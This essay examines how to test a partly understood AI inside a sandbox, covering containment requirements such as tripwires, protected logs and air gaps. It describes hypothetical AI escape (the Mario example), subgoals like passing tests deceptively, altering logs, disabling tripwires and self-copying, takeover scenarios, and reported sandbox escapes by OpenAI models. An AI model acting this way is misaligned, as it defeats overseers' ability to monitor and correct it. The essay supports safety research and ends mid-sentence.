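# Testing a partly understood AI in isolation before its first unrestricted run

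## The three questions a first test has to answer

A boxed test runs an AI system inside an arrangement that limits what the system can affect or learn outside the test. Writers on AI risk call this arrangement a box, while engineers, who build it from isolated computers and restricted network connections, usually call it a sandbox. For a long time the discussion was about machines nobody had built, but it now includes commercial products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a policy of training the company's most advanced models in sandboxes with no live internet access.

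A group needs such a test when it has built a system that it only partly understands. Its members know how they built the system but cannot predict everything it will do, and they have not yet run it without restrictions. An unrestricted run would be the quickest way to find out what they have built, but it could cause harm.

A first test has to answer whether the system works, how capable it is, and whether it is friendly. The system works if the basic mechanisms it needs in order to function at all, such as learning, planning, memory and response to reward, work. These can fail for mundane reasons, such as a reward signal with the wrong sign or a memory that never stores anything, and such failures don't indicate how clever the design is. Capability means what the system can do when it tries, as distinct from what it tends to do. Friendliness is the older term for an AI's having goals and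 behaviour that are good for people, now usually called alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes alignment as how far one can trust a model to behave as intended in every situation it might meet, and concedes that nobody can test this exhaustively, so evaluators have to work from proxies.

A developer's response depends on what the tests find. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) separates evaluations of what a system can do from evaluations that look for problematic behaviour. If the system is notably good at hacking or biology, the developer may make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If it lies, or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

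A single observation, however, often bears on all three questions without settling any of them. If the system does nothing in its test environment, it may be broken, it may work but be too weak for the task, or it may be able to do the task and be holding back, for good reasons or bad ones. An evaluator who records "no harmful behaviour" in this case has learned very little about whether the system is friendly, because if it cannot plan, the test cannot show whether it would plan against anyone.

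### The awkward order

An engineer would like to check that the system runs, measure its capability, and form a view of its behaviour before connecting it to anything that matters. But the precautions for the first run ought to depend on how capable the system is. One that can barely plan will do little damage with an internet connection, whatever its goals, while one that is expert at breaking into computers may do a great deal, even if it is only careless. So the developer needs an estimate of capability to decide how to run the system, but ordinarily gets that estimate by running it.

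Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold must have adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold must have them during development, even if no one plans to deploy it. The rule is sensible, but someone has to find out that the model has reached the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the rule to Astra, an unreleased model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability. The company then extended its monitoring requirement, which already covered training runs and evaluations, to every use of Astra with tools. Evidence of hacking ability comes mostly from running a model, so OpenAI must have run Astra to some extent before the stricter rule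 applied.

Measuring capability properly can also make a run more dangerous than ordinary use. If a model refuses a task, the evaluator does not learn whether it could have done it. Evaluators therefore often use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's guardrails, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out. This removes some of the restraint that a test of friendliness would measure. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 were helpful-only versions.

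Developers can partly get around this by estimating from smaller training runs. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of that summer on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved. It is uncertain how well such estimates apply to larger runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

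Some problems also appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave a limited number of staff access to an unreleased model, designed to work alone for very long periods, and observed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and later restored limited access. This is the company's account of its own model, but it is admitting something against its own interest, so there seems little reason to doubt the central point.

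### The proposal of March 2015

The problem came up in nearly these terms on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much early writing about AI risk. In *Boxing an AI?*, the user tailcalled (2015) began with the usual picture of a box, in which the AI reaches the world only through a chat terminal with one person, the gatekeeper. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, had played the boxed AI in two typed conversations. By tailcalled's account, he persuaded the person playing gatekeeper to let him out both times, though Yudkowsky called such results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

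To get round the gatekeeper, tailcalled suggested not telling the AI about the box. The experimenters would connect it to a sufficiently advanced game, set up the right reward channels and see what happened. The game would be a simulated world in which the AI acted instead of acting on the real one. Once the basics worked, the experimenters could add more copies of the AI, see whether they cooperated, and adjust their morality until they acted sensibly. The idea was that an AI that did not know it was in a box would not be able to leave it. Several commenters doubted that the AI would remain unaware of the box, or that a game could show how it would treat people. Evaluators now use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model recognises, or says, that it is in a test.

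In reply to critics, tailcalled narrowed the claim. The purpose was to "test if the basics of the AI works", even while nobody could be sure it was intelligent, and possibly, depending on the design, to provide a place to test friendliness too. It was not to make friendliness unnecessary. The original post had gone almost directly from checking that the basics worked to adjusting the AI's morals. The reply separates the two much more clearly and is the better version of the idea.

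In another comment, tailcalled put the question most plainly as "does this AI work?" This included general problems of intelligence and rationality, and whether the system would "wirehead" itself by taking control of its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. Testing the AI in a box might or might not reveal wireheading, depending on how its makers had built it. The question also covered whether the AI's values were stable. Testers could give the AI values that are easy to measure, put it in an environment where it can modify itself, and track those values. They need not be moral values, since the test is only whether they last.

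The worked example was Factorio, a computer game that involves learning, planning and logistics. The experimenters could connect the AI to the game and see how well it produced goods, fought off aliens and learned about its surroundings. This test more or less combines the questions of whether the system works and how capable it is. A high output of goods would show that the system works and give a first indication of its capability. If output were low, the experimenters wouldn't know from that alone whether the system was faulty, weak or badly connected to the game.

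The example does not test friendliness, and tailcalled did not claim that it did. A test of morality would depend on how the AI identified the beings it was supposed to care for. Computer-controlled characters in a role-playing game might be enough if the AI recognised humans by crude rules of thumb. If it used a more general criterion, such as intelligence or self-awareness, the experimenters might need a very different setup, and tailcalled thought speculation about the details was "probably very unproductive" until someone had decided how to implement morality. Even then, the game would be only one of a batch of tests and proofs.

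All of this comes from a forum post and its comments, with no system or experiment to support it. The claim about basic mechanisms is modest and mostly plausible: an AI that cannot learn or plan in a simple, orderly game will probably not do so anywhere else. The thread gives too little support for concluding that an AI that succeeds in the game will also succeed outside it.

### What "switching on" means for a present-day model

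The alternative, which tailcalled thought obviously dangerous, was "just turning the AI on". The phrase suggests a finished machine that does nothing until someone switches it on. Large language models, the kind of system AI companies now build, have no clear moment when they first start doing things.

A model of this kind is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The developer first sets them at random, so the network initially produces noise. In the long first phase, pretraining, a program feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. The model's predictions are used only to calculate the error, so it cannot act on anything. In a limited sense, this phase already shows whether the system works, since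 the error either falls or does not. The model also becomes more capable during pretraining, and the developer can sample its capabilities by saving a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and giving the copy some tasks.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader or a person scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. For many tasks the model has tools. It writes a command, the software around it (the harness) runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes another. From this stage on, the model's output has effects, and the container keeps them inside the test. The container is the software and hardware that enforce the box and protect the test's records.

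OpenAI considered training runs of this type on advanced models, and its own staff's use of such models, to be its highest-risk work because they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems, and internal or external networks. The company had concentrated its monitoring there, but it disclosed that the monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools.

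A model may act through tools during training before anyone has evaluated it. Because the weights change throughout the run, an evaluation of last week's checkpoint is an evaluation of a slightly different model. The model's actions could also plausibly have effects outside the company. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in September 2026 a system still in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

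The next stage is internal deployment, in which a company's employees use the model for practical work before the public gets it, or without the public ever getting it. The model's access grows considerably at this stage. OpenAI staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to a summary of the company's policy in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that an accident during internal deployment is like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but set no minimum standard for what the description must contain.

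Public release comes last, although from outside it looks like the moment a model is switched on. Some checks have begun to move earlier. OpenAI now holds that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced models of its time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only that stage, not internal or external deployment. Outside evaluators are also starting to check models earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo Research, another evaluator, will have access to some models OpenAI has not released.

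First activation, the first time a system runs in a form that could act on the world, is therefore hard to date for a model of this kind. It is best treated as a series of steps, each with a somewhat different model and a wider reach. At every step, testers have to ask again whether the model works, what it can do and whether it is friendly. OpenAI divides the series into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when the model's alignment is less certain, and gives more weight to alignment and system-level controls as access widens. Much of the evidence that the model is aligned enough for wider access has to come from the runs inside the sandbox.

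## The argument for testing early and against an open first run

A group with a partly understood system can run it in isolation, run it openly, or leave it off and study it on paper. Much of the argument for isolation comes from work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy thought that the first AGI would probably appear, bugs included, in an experiment to test how well it did its task or to look for undesirable behaviour. A team could also design a program for a fairly narrow range of tasks and unexpectedly end up with human-level general intelligence, in which case it might run the experiment without suitable caution.

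A team that knows its system is dangerous will presumably take precautions, but in this scenario the team with the dangerous system believes it is running an ordinary program and has no reason to. The only way to cover such a case is to routinely box a whole class of experiments, including many that would have been harmless. Routine boxing has to take little effort, and Babcock and colleagues accepted this. For the research of 2016, they thought that nothing more demanding than adopting a software library was necessary or likely to catch on, though they doubted that this would be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so this view of what is necessary and likely to catch on is out of date for the most advanced developers.

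### A system that plays Mario

Babcock and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system about as capable as one of the smartest humans, which its makers train to play the video game Super Mario Brothers with a high score as its only objective. It starts with running and jumping, then explores everything else that the game allows, including effects that the programmers would call bugs. The system treats these like any other feature of the game. Human players have already used bugs to create useful objects, skip levels, jump to the victory screen and make the console run their own code. With that code they can set the score to 2^31 − 1, a little over two billion, which is the largest number the game's score field can hold.

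The system might stop there, since it has the game's highest possible score. But some testing software copies the score into a larger number format before passing it to the learning system, so a system that can reach beyond the game could get a much higher score. In the story, the system finds another weakness and runs code on the host computer. It has now left two restricted environments, and its score has risen by many orders of magnitude each time. Depending on how the server is set up, it may go on to discover people, the internet, and many other games of Mario with low scores.

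Each step of the story is conditional, and Babcock and colleagues allow that the result could be harmless. No experiment supports it. The story is still useful because it describes how a system could get out without ill will or any idea that it is confined. In tailcalled's proposal, the AI was supposed to stay in its game because it did not know about the box. The Mario player doesn't know about its box either, at least at first, but it leaves because it keeps looking for points and some are outside the game. So keeping a system ignorant of the box is not enough if the software that runs the game has security flaws.

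A system under test may also develop aims about the test itself. Babcock and colleagues listed five subgoals they expected across a wide range of designs, whatever the final goal. A system that knows it exists and has goals would want systems like itself to continue existing, since they would keep pursuing the same goals. If it knows it is being tested, it would want to pass, even when the testers are looking for a property it lacks. It would also want to control the test environment, to gain information and leverage. If it knows or guesses that an outside world exists, it would want to influence that world, for example by placing copies of itself on other computers. Finally, it would want to find any security weaknesses that would make these things possible.

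Nearly every item on the list requires the system to know something. A program that has no notion of a test cannot try to pass one, so the list applies to fairly advanced systems and hardly at all to one whose memory does not yet work. Babcock and colleagues add that some systems would have none of these subgoals. In a later paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) suggest that the general theory behind the list would be useful even if it were false, as a sort of upper bound on how difficult containment could be. That is a reasonable way to decide how strong to make a box, but it does not estimate how likely an accident is, and the argument does not support using the list to predict what any particular system will do.

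The list does lead to a circularity. To run a system safely, developers need an estimate of its capability and some idea of its motives, but they learn about both mainly by running it in tests. As Babcock and colleagues write, "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". Motives are harder to test than capability, because a system that wants to pass can affect the result.

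Developers can avoid the circle of needing an earlier test to justify every test if they have some other reason to think the first one is safe. They might know that the system is far too small to do damage, or have a box that would contain it even if it turned out to be much more intelligent than they expected. The result of the first test can then justify a slightly riskier one. Both kinds of reason are easiest to find at the beginning of development, which is the main argument for testing early.

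### A decision example

Some invented numbers illustrate how the choice depends on risk. Suppose that learning whether the system works is worth b = 10, the box costs c = 2, and an accident costs L = 10,000, all in the same units. Let p be the probability that an open run causes the accident. The box cuts that probability to rp, with r = 0.1. The expected values are then:

- open run: b − pL = 10 − 10,000p
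- boxed run: b − c − rpL = 8 − 1,000p
- no run: 0

An open run is better than a boxed one only if the box costs more than the expected loss it prevents, so p must be below c/((1 − r)L). With these numbers, that is 2/9,000, or about 0.022%. A boxed run is better than no run as long as p is below (b − c)/(rL), which is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. If p is above 0.8%, the group should leave the system off.

| Chance of accident in an open run (p) | Open run | Boxed run | Best choice |
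|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 7.9 | Open |
| 0.1% | 0 | 7 | Boxed |
| 0.5% | −40 | 3 | Boxed |
| 1% | −90 | −2 | No run |

If the chance of an accident is between 0.1% and 0.8%, an open run is worse than no run, but a boxed run is still worthwhile, so the test is only worth doing in the box. Even at lower risks, a group should use the box unless it can put the chance of an accident below about one in 4,500, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that precise about a new kind of system. If the accident were ten times as harmful, these thresholds would be ten times lower.

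The least realistic assumption is that r is constant, because a box that stops nearly everything a clumsy program does may stop very little of what a brilliant one does. Babcock and colleagues found that, within the previous two years, critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in every major sandboxing product they looked at, and they saw no reason to think any of them would hold a system smarter than people. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was more pessimistic. He thought an unfriendly AI well above the human level would probably be a total loss for humanity even in a locked basement with no internet access and only a text terminal, which would put r close to 1.

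As r rises, the range in which boxing is the best choice narrows from both ends. At r = 0.5, the range runs from 0.04% to 0.16%. It disappears when r reaches 1 − c/b, here 0.8, so a box that costs a fifth of what the test is worth has to remove more than a fifth of the risk, whatever the size of the accident.

Uncertainty about capability makes matters worse. Suppose the group is 99% sure that its system is weak and gives a 1% chance to its being very capable. In an open run, a weak system would have a 0.01% chance of causing the accident, and a capable one a 10% chance. Boxing cuts the risk to a hundredth for the weak system but only to a half for the capable one. The overall chance of an accident is then about 0.11% in an open run and 0.05% in a boxed one. The box removes only a little over half the risk, even though the system is almost certainly weak enough for the box to work very well.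 Nearly all the open-run risk comes from the capable system, so the overall reduction depends mainly on how well the box works against it.

Boxing is still the best of the three choices here, with a value of about 3, compared with −1 for an open run. But the example also assumes that the group learns as much from a boxed run as from an open one, which is doubtful if the system behaves differently in a box.

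### Whether early systems give warning

Most unfinished programs do nothing dangerous. They crash, repeat themselves or produce nonsense, so a group that isolates every one of them will mostly waste its money. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs on connected machines with no formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for all practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues are less sure that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. It isn't justified for every system now in development either, given that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

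The objection is more serious if capability grows gradually. The economist Robin Hanson expects progress to come from many modest improvements spread over many projects. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that before there is an incredibly powerful AI there will be one that is merely very powerful. Specifically, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects AI's usefulness to improve fairly smoothly because developers try to make it useful. On this view, the first AI accidents will be small, and developers will learn from them.

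In the decision example, that means L is small when p first becomes noticeable. If the worst accident causes a loss of 100 instead of 10,000, an open run is the best choice until p reaches about 2.2%. So gradual growth weakens the case for an expensive box, but not the case for testing early, because it implies that developers will learn something from tests of weak systems about the stronger ones that follow.

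The opposite view is that capability may jump. Babcock and colleagues describe a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's capability rises very rapidly after some critical point. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI as good at AI research as its makers improves itself, and each improvement helps it find more. Babcock and colleagues note that experts disagree considerably about whether this will happen. Even if capability rises gradually, an AI that overtakes people may be able to form plans it could not form before.

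Yudkowsky argues that a technology's effects can jump suddenly even if the technology itself develops continuously. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, it was nearly critical but produced very little power. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. A slightly weaker AI may well precede the dangerous one, but it may give little warning and exist for only a short time.

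Both sides argue largely from analogy. Human evolution is a single case, and Christiano can fairly reply that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful. But a developer can choose a first test without settling the dispute. If growth is gradual, the box is a modest waste. If there is a jump, a group that already uses a box routinely will at least avoid an open run, although its box may fail. An open run during a jump is a much worse error than an unnecessary box, which favours the box unless it takes a lot of time or money.

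### When the safeguards have to be ready

As early as 2001, Yudkowsky argued that developers should build safeguards before they become necessary. How soon a hard takeoff becomes possible, he reasoned, depends on the AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on how much work its makers have done on friendliness, so they cannot assume that work will be ready in time. He advised any commercial project that seriously expected to surpass human intelligence to build in each structural safeguard one step before it is needed. A non-profit project could do so two or more steps ahead. For example, before an AI can resist changes to its goals, it should already treat those goals as possibly mistaken and the programmers' statements as evidence about the right ones.

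Yudkowsky's example of a first activation without safeguards is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules of thumb. No system of its kind had existed before Lenat switched it on. Yudkowsky thought the risk of a hard takeoff was tiny but real, given what people knew at the time, and as far as he was aware, nobody had considered it. The only protection was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible.

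For self-improving programs like Eurisko, he proposed an "improvements counter" that records how many improvements the program has made to itself since a programmer last approved its progress. A program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day might stop improving itself and alert the programmers when the count reaches 50,000. If the count still reaches 51,000, the program saves its state and shuts down. The software checks the count at every improvement because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. Almost every alarm would have a cause other than takeoff, but having the team present when the program changed quickly would still be useful.

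Yudkowsky called this a makeshift. The counter would miss a jump in the quality of improvements, or a program that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. A sufficiently advanced AI might also notice the mechanism and remove it, perhaps taking it for a bug. He did not want friendliness to depend on an AI's having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such measures might work well for a time and then fail completely. This is a much stronger objection to keeping tailcalled's AI unaware permanently than to using an unaware AI for an early test. Babcock and colleagues likewise treat containment as a tool for testing and development, not as a long-term solution.

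### First critical tries

The argument about sudden jumps often ends in the claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because they will not be able to learn from failure. *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines what this means. An action is a critical try if it relies on an assumption and would be disastrous if that assumption were false. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one example, because someone killed by poison in the water could not learn from the mistake. The sip is not worrying, since poison is extremely unlikely. The lack of a second chance is worrying only when there is also a reasonable chance of failure.

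People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to give them confidence. According to Carlsmith, a core part of the worry about AI is that this will not work, perhaps because AIs will actively frustrate attempts to learn about their motives. A boxed test is one such lower-stakes setting, so its usefulness before a critical try depends on how closely the system's situation and behaviour in the box resemble those outside it.

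Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first point at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. From then on, safety depends on what the AIs choose to do rather than on limits to what they can do. People may not know when that point has come. A single AI might have the advantage, or several might have it only if they coordinated. Several might also disempower humanity without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period or even over a long one.

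He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from gaining such an advantage, and plausibly can, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Coordination among AIs is harder to rule out, because people will probably rely on some AIs to restrain others. Uncoordinated power-seeking within a short period is even harder to rule out, since cutting communication between the AIs would not prevent it. If the attempts are spread over a longer period, people have more time to notice and correct each one.

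The single AI is the most relevant case for a first activation, and the essay narrows the claim that developers get only one critical try. Most first runs will not be critical tries in this sense, and developers can learn from failures short of catastrophe, including a takeover attempt they catch. But a boxed test of one copy gives little evidence about what many copies would do together.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is more pessimistic. It argues that at least some aspects of system design will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt in the real world. If that is right, boxed tests can help build and correct the theory but cannot replace it.

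### Examining the system without running it

To replace a risky run with analysis, developers would need a good theory of what the AI will do, and nobody has one for a partly understood AI. Physicists had such a theory of the reactions involved when they considered, before the Trinity nuclear test of 1945, whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they could calculate the answer. Yudkowsky reports an alleged estimate of a three-in-a-million chance, and cites the paper in which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller later set out calculations showing that it could not happen.

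Developers can still inspect the code. Source code that nobody runs cannot harm anyone, and reading it may reveal a reward signal with the wrong sign or a network connection that should not be there. They can also run parts of the system separately, for instance by giving the memory some items to store and checking that it returns them. Such tests are good for finding ordinary faults in the basic mechanisms, and they are easy and safe enough to do before any boxed run.

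Testing components separately works less well for behaviour that depends on the whole system. A component that exchanges large quantities of numbers with the others needs realistic input from them, and without it the developers may see behaviour that would never occur in the assembled system. In a large language model, the code is only a small part of what matters. The model's abilities lie in its weights, which cannot be read the way code can and do not divide neatly into modules. The weights are also the product of training, so the system has already run in some form by the time there is anything to inspect. Babcock and colleagues regard testing as a complement to good design and a clear understanding of the system, and it seems to complement inspection in the same way.

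Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no general method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is safe. They imagine experts testing a perfectly contained superintelligence to decide whether to let it out, and ask whether the experts could guarantee a correct verdict. Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

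Suppose some procedure always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program will harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I, which harms nobody, and then performs a harmful action. The new program reaches the harmful action if and only if T stops on I, so applying the procedure to it would reveal whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

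To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any program and perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. As they state it, the theorem says that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. If superintelligence is such a property, no general procedure can detect it.

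The result is much narrower than it seems, so it matters less than it otherwise would to a group that cannot say whether its system is intelligent. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that developers want to know about the particular program they have built, not about arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also observes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs, although it argues that powerful AI is uncontainable anyway.

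The assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any program does not establish the stronger conclusion. CSER replies that developers could in principle design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but that does not make people unpredictable in principle.

Complex programs can have consequences that nobody intended, and CSER considers this a great potential source of risk. It does not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict in practice.

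The claim about recognising superintelligence has a further weakness. Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, not every property of the machine that computes it. Whether a Turing machine has more than a hundred states is a non-trivial property, for instance, but anyone can decide it by counting. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, formalises traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has them. Deciding such a trait is therefore not necessarily impossible, but this finding does not supply a method for doing so. Fox calls certainty about a system's behaviour a tremendously high bar because it requires a formal proof. The objection applies more directly to the claim about intelligence than to the proof about harm, which uses the halting problem and does not need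 Rice's theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate methods, which in the best case would leave an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. That would disappoint a group that wanted certainty, but the decision example requires only a low enough probability of an accident.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a test with a time limit. It is decidable whether a given program does something harmful within its first million steps, on a given input and in a fully specified simulated world, because testers can run it there and check. They cannot, in general, infer from a limited run what the program will do later. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only five working states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Someone who watched only the first 47 million steps could not have told from that alone whether it would ever stop.

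## Two ways to build the test box

Developers can build a test box by limiting either what a system can do or what information it has. Engineers mostly limit what the system can do, and the box then has to work even if the system detects that it is being tested. The other approach puts the system in a simulated world with no information about the real one, so it has no particular reason to look for a way out. Proposals for such worlds come mainly from philosophers and forum writers, and nobody seems to have built a complete one.

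### Limiting what the system can do

Babcock and colleagues want a container to make tests safe and their results trustworthy. Ideally, developers could describe everything the AI does as a series of function calls that always give the same output for the same input and change nothing else. The container prevents departures from this ideal. Babcock and colleagues list six requirements, each of which also guards against a specific mistake in interpreting the results.

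The container should have no unintended input or output channels, so that developers know exactly what the system interacts with. Internet access is the obvious example, but a system might also pick up data that an earlier test left on the disk. If it then solves a hard problem, the testers will conclude that it can reason, when it may only have found the answer in that data.

The test box should protect the logs and debugging information from the system being tested, so that a programmer who inspects them sees the computation it actually performed. Otherwise the testers may take a clean log as proof that nothing happened, even though the system altered it. An AI could do this without being deceptive, since a faulty program can overwrite its own log by accident.

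The container also needs reliable checks that run during the test and stop the system if it seems to be malfunctioning or has got past part of its confinement. Babcock and colleagues call these checks tripwires. The AI should be unable to remove its tripwires or examine them in detail, even if it can examine the rest of itself. Otherwise it might disable a tripwire or learn to avoid setting it off, and the testers might mistake the lack of an alarm for good behaviour.

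Reproducibility means developers can add measuring instruments, run the system again on the same inputs and get the same result. Any randomness should come from a recorded starting number, called a seed. Without reproducibility, developers may mistake a fluke for a stable trait. They may also credit a change in the reward signal with removing an odd behaviour that would have disappeared anyway.

After each test, a secure reset should return the hardware, including its firmware (the low-level software built into a device), to its original state. Otherwise, developers could mistake something left behind by an old version of the system for the work of a new one, or believe they have deleted a system when part of it remains.

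Finally, tests that run at the same time or on the same hardware should be unable to communicate. Suppose a fault shows up in 20% of independent runs. Ten clean runs would then happen only about 11% of the time (0.8^10), so they are fairly good evidence that the fault is absent. But if nine copies follow the first one's behavior, ten clean runs would happen 80% of the time and would be no better evidence than a single clean run.

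In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, though they believed developers could build it from existing techniques and a few new components. They recommended several overlapping layers of protection, with monitoring in the outer layers, so that a flaw in one layer would not defeat the whole container. Their paper is a design analysis and includes no trial of a finished container. Its account of how a test can mislead is better supported than its optimism about building a container, because the mistakes it describes can occur with ordinary software.

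### Why disconnecting the computer is not enough

The simplest container is a computer with no network connection, which engineers call an air gap. It removes many of the channels in the first requirement but does little to meet the others. A system on a disconnected machine may still be able to alter its log, switch off a check or leave something behind for the next test. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues give this as their main reason for not relying on air gaps, even in a laboratory where disconnection is possible. People also weaken air gaps by adding connections to work around technical problems.

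An air gap may therefore prevent harm during the test and still leave the testers with a wrong result. That is dangerous if they are using the test to decide whether to connect the system to a network, because a false pass will lead them to remove the air gap.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues classify containment by how much it burdens the developers. Light containment costs about as much as developing and using a software library, or less, as with an accessible off switch. Medium containment noticeably reduces the AI's performance or makes it harder to develop. Heavy containment severely reduces performance, ease of development or usefulness, for example by restricting the AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions so that it cannot talk anyone into releasing it.

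Heavy methods are the most likely to allow theoretical guarantees against particular weaknesses, although the labels don't directly measure strength. In 2016 nearly all research was on heavy methods, and Babcock and colleagues knew of no studies of which lighter measures worked best.

A very restrictive box may also be worse in practice. The 2017 guidelines from Babcock and colleagues warn against a container that is usable only until a researcher breaks something essential to security to get round a limitation. Incompatible tools or a tedious set-up could be enough to cause this. Heavy containment also reduces what a test can show. A system that may only choose between A, B and C cannot show that it can manage a long project, so a developer who wants to measure planning has to give it more freedom.

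How much freedom testers can safely give the system depends on how intelligent it is. Babcock and colleagues think testers should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence, and should handle even its logs with great care above a higher level.

### What results from a sandbox can establish

People can misread a test's results even when the container works perfectly. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), from Fujitsu Research of Europe, sets out a framework for deciding which conclusions a sandboxed test supports. The paper is mostly about robots, vehicles and industrial control, but the framework also covers software agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks.

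They describe a sandbox as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). In tailcalled's proposed test with the game Factorio, the parts would be roughly these:

- U, the system under test: the AI.
- E, the environment: the game.
- B, the boundary: the container around the AI and the game.
- C, the conditions that testers can vary: maps, starting resources and the strength of the aliens.
- M, the measurements: for example, how many goods the AI produces.
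- I, the means of intervention: a way to pause or stop the run.
- A, the preserved records: logs, software versions and random seeds.
- R, the remaining risk: whatever could still go wrong, such as an undiscovered flaw in the game's software.

The test can show directly that the AI had some property in the scenarios the testers ran. To draw a conclusion about use outside the sandbox, the testers must also assume that the environment resembles the real one where it matters, that the scenarios cover the important cases, that the measurements would reveal a problem, and that the results transfer. Singh and colleagues add assumptions about how well the boundary contains harm and about who reviews the records. They want testers to state all of these assumptions so that other people can challenge them.

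They also list what each neighbouring kind of test cannot establish by itself:

| Kind of test | What it does well | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method | Compares systems on a narrow property | Safety in use, or behaviour outside the set tasks |
| Simulator | Repeats many variations at low risk | That the results hold in the real world |
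| Cyber range, a contained network for practising attack and defence | Shows how systems behave under attack | Physical safety, unless the test includes physical effects |
| Digital twin, a model linked by data to a real machine | Follows and replays the machine's behaviour | Safety in use; the data link may add risks |
| Regulatory sandbox, a trial under official supervision | Helps regulators learn and documents the process | That the technology works, or is safe to deploy |
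| AI sandbox, in the sense defined above | Ties results to recorded conditions and assumptions | Anything outside those conditions |

Most real tests combine several of these. Combining them can fill a gap in the evidence, but each new connection is another place where commands or data may cross the boundary.

To limit overstatement, Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule. Testers list every kind of evidence that a claim D cannot do without, and grade each one Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. If e(d) is the grade of item d, the support for the claim is at most

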